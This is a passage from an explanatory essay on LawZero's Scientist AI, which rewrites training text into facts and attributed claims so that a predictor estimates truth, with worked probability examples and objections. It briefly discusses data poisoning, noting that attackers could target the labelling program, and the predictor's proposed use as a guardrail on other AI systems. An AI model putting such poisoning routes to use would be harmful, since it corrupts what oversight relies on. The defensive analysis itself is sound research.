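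Sturgeon and colleagues also found that prompting a model to play a role had little effect on the probe scores, but Slocum and colleagues found that prompts could make an ordinary probe classify false claims as true. The results may differ because Slocum and colleagues tried to convince the model that a claim was true, while Sturgeon and colleagues told it to speak as somebody else.

Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track how coherent a statement is, or how likely it is to appear in text, rather than whether the model believes it. Their figures give some reason to suspect this. After the model was trained on answers in character, the old falsehoods scored 0.43, a rise of only 0.05, so they must have scored about 0.38 before that training. That is well above the average for false statements, perhaps because so many people once wrote these falsehoods down as true.

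## AI systems built to separate assertion from truth

A language model ordinarily learns to predict text, which it can do well without working out which of the text is true. Labelling false documents doesn't reliably help, since models have often ignored the labels and learned from the documents anyway. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won a Turing Award in 2018, wants to change both the form of the text and what the model learns to do with it. LawZero, the nonprofit he founded in Montreal, is developing Scientist AI, a system that would estimate how likely a statement is to be true instead of producing what a person would probably say. Bengio's main aim is a predictor honest enough to check the actions of other AI systems, but the system's design also amounts to a model of testimony that covers a whole training corpus.

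### Turning claims into records

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) set out the design formally in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Before training, a program rewrites the source text as two kinds of records, a step they call contextualization. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a computer program or a proven statement. A communication act records what a named source uttered, with the place and date. Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, called the rewriting "truthification" because it turns sentences that may be false into sentences that are true. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, gives the example of Ptolemy, whose claim that the Sun revolves around the Earth is false, although it is true that he wrote it.

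Anything doubtful is treated as a communication act, including tweets and the claims in scientific papers. In Bengio and colleagues' example, a record states that the Flat Earth Society's FAQ said in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s². The record is true whether or not the Earth is accelerating that way. Their example of a verified fact, "The Earth orbits the Sun", is odd because it is a conclusion from many measurements, and they say elsewhere that scientific theories should count as communication acts. They allow the designers to treat some scientific statements as facts, so someone has to decide which statements qualify.

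The predictor's target is an ordinary Bayesian posterior. Let D be all the records, P₀ the prior, y the statement you are asking about and x any context you supply:

P(y given x) = P₀(y given x and D)

If your neighbour says that the library is open, the data D record that she said so, and whether the library is open remains a latent variable. The posterior can't be calculated exactly with so many variables, so a neural network that Bengio and colleagues call the Predictor learns to approximate it. A second component, the Explainer, proposes latent statements that might account for a record, and the Predictor assigns them probabilities. Whenever the data record somebody claiming X, the Explainer must include "X is true" among the possible causes. The Predictor therefore has to assign a probability to X itself, even on subjects where the data contain no verified facts.

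Records of facts and records of what people say both use ordinary language, but they differ in form. A user asks her question in the factual form, because the other form would only tell her what somebody would say. In Fornasiere and colleagues' plan for a public version, users could ask only in "fact mode".

### One post on a forum

Suppose the data include this record: "On Sunday, Maya wrote on the town forum, 'Great, the library is open tomorrow.'" Monday is a public holiday, so the prior probability that the library is open is 0.3. Say there is a 0.5 chance that Maya has checked and writes sincerely, a 0.4 chance that she is repeating last year's hours, and a 0.1 chance that she has checked and is being sarcastic. Last year's hours are no guide to this year's and were equally likely to be "open" or "shut". The record can then arise in four ways:

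- The library is open, and she checked and means it: 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15.
- The library is open, and she is repeating last year's hours: 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.06.
- The library is shut, and she is repeating last year's hours: 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.14.
- The library is shut, and she is being sarcastic: 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07.

The first two make up half the total, so the system answers "Is the library open on Monday?" with a probability of 0.5. Other records can change how the system interprets this one. If it also has last year's notice, which says "open", Maya is more likely to have copied it, and the probability falls to 0.44. If the notice says "shut", she can't have copied it, and the probability rises to 0.68.

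Nobody would type these numbers into Scientist AI. The Predictor would have to learn them, or something that does the same work, from the rest of its data. Most of the models in the earlier sections describe a part of that task:

| Subject of the earlier models | What the predictor has to learn |
|---|---|
| Reliability | How closely this author or outlet follows the truth on this subject |
| Dependence between sources | Which records go back to the same witness, press release or mistake |
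| Retelling | Whether the first speaker really said what a later one attributes to her |
| Goals | What the writer wanted, and what she would have written if the facts had been different |
| Nonliteral meaning | What she meant the words to convey |

The rule about including "X is true" helps with some of these more than others. If Ben writes that Ana said the library is open, the rule adds the claim that Ana said it, and applying the rule again adds the claim that the library is open. But if a friend says that her kettle cost a thousand dollars, the rule supplies only the literal price, and without its help the Explainer has to generate the hypothesis that she is annoyed. Generics are also difficult, since "mosquitoes carry malaria" can be true without showing the predictor how many do.

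Dependence between reports matters most in the flat-Earth example. Fornasiere and colleagues imagine an internet flooded with pages saying that the Earth is flat. They say an ordinary model trained on it would repeat the claim unless it was later corrected, while a model trained on contextualized data would only learn more about the people who make the claim. Attribution alone can't achieve that, because a predictor that treated a thousand such pages as independent reports, each with a likelihood ratio of only 1.1, would multiply the odds of a flat Earth by about 10⁴¹. As with the witnesses to a miracle, if the predictor allowed even a one-in-a-hundred chance that a single movement would produce all the pages whatever the Earth's shape, that factor would be at most 100, and measurements of the planet would easily outweigh it.

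Ordinary models are also less likely to endorse false claims than the example suggests. In a conversation published by 80,000 Hours, the interviewer Rob Wiblin told Bengio that current models mostly reject conspiracy theories. Bengio agreed, as long as the model recognizes the theory and isn't playing the role of someone who believes it. He thinks the greater danger is prejudices that most people share, which models do pick up.

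### What the accuracy argument assumes

Bengio and colleagues call a predictor accurate if it approaches the Bayesian posterior, allows for the intended meaning of each question, and rarely gives an answer high probability when the posterior does not. They define the last condition with a number ρ. If ρ is 0.1, for example, the predictor fails on a question when it gives an answer more than 95% probability and the posterior gives that answer less than 90%. They prove that, with enough training, such failures become vanishingly rare among the questions users ask.

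The proof takes only a few lines because it assumes that training brings the predictor close to the posterior on nearly all of those questions. Much of the rest also depends on assumptions. The prior must give some weight to a correct causal model of the world, and the data must be informative and not selected to mislead. Bengio and colleagues also assume that the best explanations of the records will centrally involve real properties of the world, rather than further facts about who said what. They reason that a single fact, such as a property of a compound, can explain what many people write in many places. They describe this assumption and the one about language as premises to test.

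Even if all this holds, the guarantee is that the predictor's answers will be close to the posterior, and the posterior can be wrong. A perfect predictor that had read only one side's account of a war would report what that account justified, given the predictor's prior. Bengio and colleagues say that a system can be honest in their sense and still make mistakes.

So far the proposal is mostly theory. It lists requirements for contextualization but includes no finished algorithm or experiments. In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* still described the system as under construction. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he plans two kinds of test. One would train models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size, trained on the same data. The other would fine-tune a larger existing model, which is cheaper but loses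 the mathematical guarantees. His team has already found that most open-weight models get worse at standard benchmarks after a little fine-tuning on anything, probably because they had overfitted to the benchmarks. That makes it hard to measure whether the new training reduces a model's abilities.

Other developers have already put source information into training text. *JT-Safe* (2025) describes adding real-world context to pre-training data, partly so that a model can learn to treat preprints more cautiously than articles in good journals. *JT-SAFE-V2* (2026) extends the method to fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. This resembles the first half of Bengio's design. The second half, which remains untested, is an objective that makes the model estimate whether each claim is true. It is meant to stop the model from ignoring the labels.

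### When honesty and lying fit the same reports

If a predictor had only reports and no verified facts, it might be unable to tell a world of honest sources from one in which every source lies. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara each say whether the library is open on many holidays, and it is equally likely to be open or shut on each. Ana and Ben are right 90% of the time and Cara 80%, independently. For two sources who are right with probabilities p and q, the rate a at which they agree satisfies:

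2a − 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1)

Ana and Ben therefore agree 82% of the time, and each agrees with Cara 74% of the time. You can work backwards from these rates without visiting the library, but two sets of accuracies fit them: 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, or 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2. In the second case the neighbours usually say the opposite of the truth, so when their reports suggest that the library was open on a holiday, it was probably shut. The same tie arose with a single anti-reliable source, and neither more reports nor more witnesses can break it.

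One verified fact is nearly enough to tell the honest story from the reversed one. On a day when all three say "open", the library is open with probability 0.997 in the honest story and 0.003 in the reversed one. If the door counter shows that people went in that day, the odds of the honest story against the reversed one increase by a factor of 324.

A prior in favour of honesty also breaks the tie, but it helps less if the sources would all lie together. If you are 90% sure that the neighbours are honest as a group, no number of reports will change that figure, so when all three say "open" you can be only about 90% sure that it is. If each is separately 90% likely to be honest, their rates of agreement show that either all three tend to tell the truth or all three tend to lie, and the odds in favour of truth are 0.9³ to 0.1³, or 729 to 1.

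Logic also helps, because a source can't reverse the truth in everything she says without contradiction. Suppose she says that the library is open on Monday, that it isn't open on Tuesday, and that it isn't open on both days. These statements can't all be false, because the library would then be shut on Monday but open on both days. Bengio and colleagues rely on a similar idea when they argue that a latent variable with the wrong meaning will fail to fit the paraphrases, entailments and measurements connected with it. But a careful liar can describe a consistent false world. If the library is open on Monday but not Tuesday, she could say that it is shut on Monday and open on Tuesday, and then truthfully add that it isn't open on both days.

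Verified facts also help a predictor judge a source's other statements only if the source behaves the same way everywhere. Suppose an official might be honest throughout, or might tell the truth whenever someone could check and lie about his motives, which nobody can check. If you start with odds of nine to one in favor of the honest official over this kind of liar, and then verify a hundred of his statements, the odds are still nine to one, because both kinds of official would have passed every check. Bengio's firmest facts are theorems and the outputs of computer programs, which are very little evidence about whether officials lie. He told 80,000 Hours that their main purpose is to teach the system the factual form of language, and that it couldn't be trained without any. For human affairs, he expects it to rely on whether explanations fit together and on what it has learned about its sources.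 When these favor neither explanation, the predictor's conclusion depends on its prior, and a predictor that is faithful to its posterior should report the uncertainty.

### Speaker models written by hand

Another way to separate assertion from truth is to write the model of the speaker explicitly and use a language model only to connect it with ordinary sentences. In *From Word Models to World Models*, Wong and colleagues (2023) use a language model to translate sentences into a probabilistic program, code that defines a generative model, and leave the inference to the program. In one example, the program describes tug-of-war matches, with each player's strength as a latent variable, and reports of who won change the estimates of strength. The translation treats these reports as true, much as a literal listener would. A modeller who doubted the person reporting the matches would have to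 add a model of that person to the program.

In *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind*, Ying and colleagues (2024) study how people judge statements about what somebody believes. People watched a player search for keys in a simple game and rated claims about her beliefs, for example that she thinks a key is probably in a certain box. In the researchers' system, a language model translates each statement into a logical formula, and a hand-built model of a rational player infers her beliefs from her moves. The system's ratings matched people's more closely than those of the language models they compared it with. Similarly, in the kettle experiments, language models did far better when researchers fed the models' estimates into Kao's equations.

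The advantage of such systems is that their assumptions are visible. In the forum example, anyone who thinks Maya is sarcastic more often than one time in ten can change the number and see how the answer changes. But the four listed explanations don't include the possibility that she was quoting a film or had mixed up the days. In later work, Wong and colleagues had the language model write a new program for each situation. This allows a wider range of explanations, but somebody has to check that the program includes the right ones.

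Scientist AI falls between the two. Its Explainer could propose any cause that language can express, and a user could read the proposals but not everything that shaped the probabilities. Bengio and colleagues concede that the network might contain beliefs that are never put into words. For a narrow task with known incentives, such as reading a set of job references, a hand-built model seems the better choice because its gaps are easier to find. Nobody could build one for the whole internet. There, the practical use of small models is probably to test learned predictors, which should give roughly the same answers in cases simple enough to calculate.

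### Objections to the design

**Labelling costs money and can be wrong.** Bengio expects training to cost about as much as it does now, since the raw text and the type of network would stay the same, but he gives no figure for rewriting the text. Even people often struggle to find the source of a claim. *FactAppeal* (2025), a scheme for marking factual claims and their sources in news, has annotators leave the type of source blank when the only attribution is "sources say". A contextualizer could correctly record such a sentence as the newspaper's report of what unnamed people said, but this would give the predictor little information.

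Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a small percentage of errors among the verified facts wouldn't make much difference. Whether that is true depends on the direction of the error and on how the system treats the label. Recording a fact as somebody's claim loses some information, but recording a false claim as a fact is worse, because a strict Bayesian gives it a probability of one, which no later evidence can lower. It is safer to treat the labeller as one more witness. If the label "fact" is right 99% of the time, it raises the probability that the library is open from 0.3 to 0.98. Two independent visitors who found it shut, and who are each right 90% of the time, would then lower it to 0.34. Bengio and colleagues recommend handling labelling errors with data checks and extra uncertainty, but their formal model assumes that every record is true.

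Training data may also contain deliberate errors. When an audience member raised data poisoning, Bengio answered that only material known to be true would get the factual label. A planted falsehood would count only as something that a website said. This defence helps, but it gives attackers a reason to target the labelling program, a threat that Bengio and colleagues leave to future work.

Testimony is sometimes the only evidence for a fact, such as what two people said to each other in private or what either of them intended. Bengio argues that the predictor should then give a probability well away from 0 and 1, which he considers better than the overconfidence of current models. This is reasonable for a system that gives advice, but a predictor used as a guardrail would block many harmless actions if it were often unsure about people's intentions. On moral questions, the system can record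 that somebody called torture wrong, whether or not moral claims can be true, but Bengio and colleagues do not guarantee that it would arrive at the moral truth.

**The factual register may not mean "true" outside the verified cases.** The predictor would learn this register largely from mathematics, software and measurements, but people would use it to ask about politics and psychology. Bengio and colleagues reply that "X is true" appears as a latent variable in every field, and that giving it its ordinary meaning is the simplest way to explain what people write. Bengio said, however, that he couldn't completely rule out that the meaning would drift.

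The variable "informed people accept X" also explains what many authors write in many languages, sometimes better than the truth of X does. For centuries, what astronomers wrote about the Sun matched Ptolemy's teaching more closely than it matched the Sun's actual behavior. A predictor could therefore learn that the factual form means "true" in mathematics and "generally accepted" in history. Bengio and colleagues suggest testing whether answers stay the same under paraphrase and translation, and whether they differ properly between the two registers. Answers based on accepted opinion would pass many of those tests, because accepted opinion is mostly consistent. A harder test would be to train the predictor on the evidence and reports that preceded the measurements that overturned an accepted view, withhold those measurements, and check whether its factual answers had begun to move away from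 that view.
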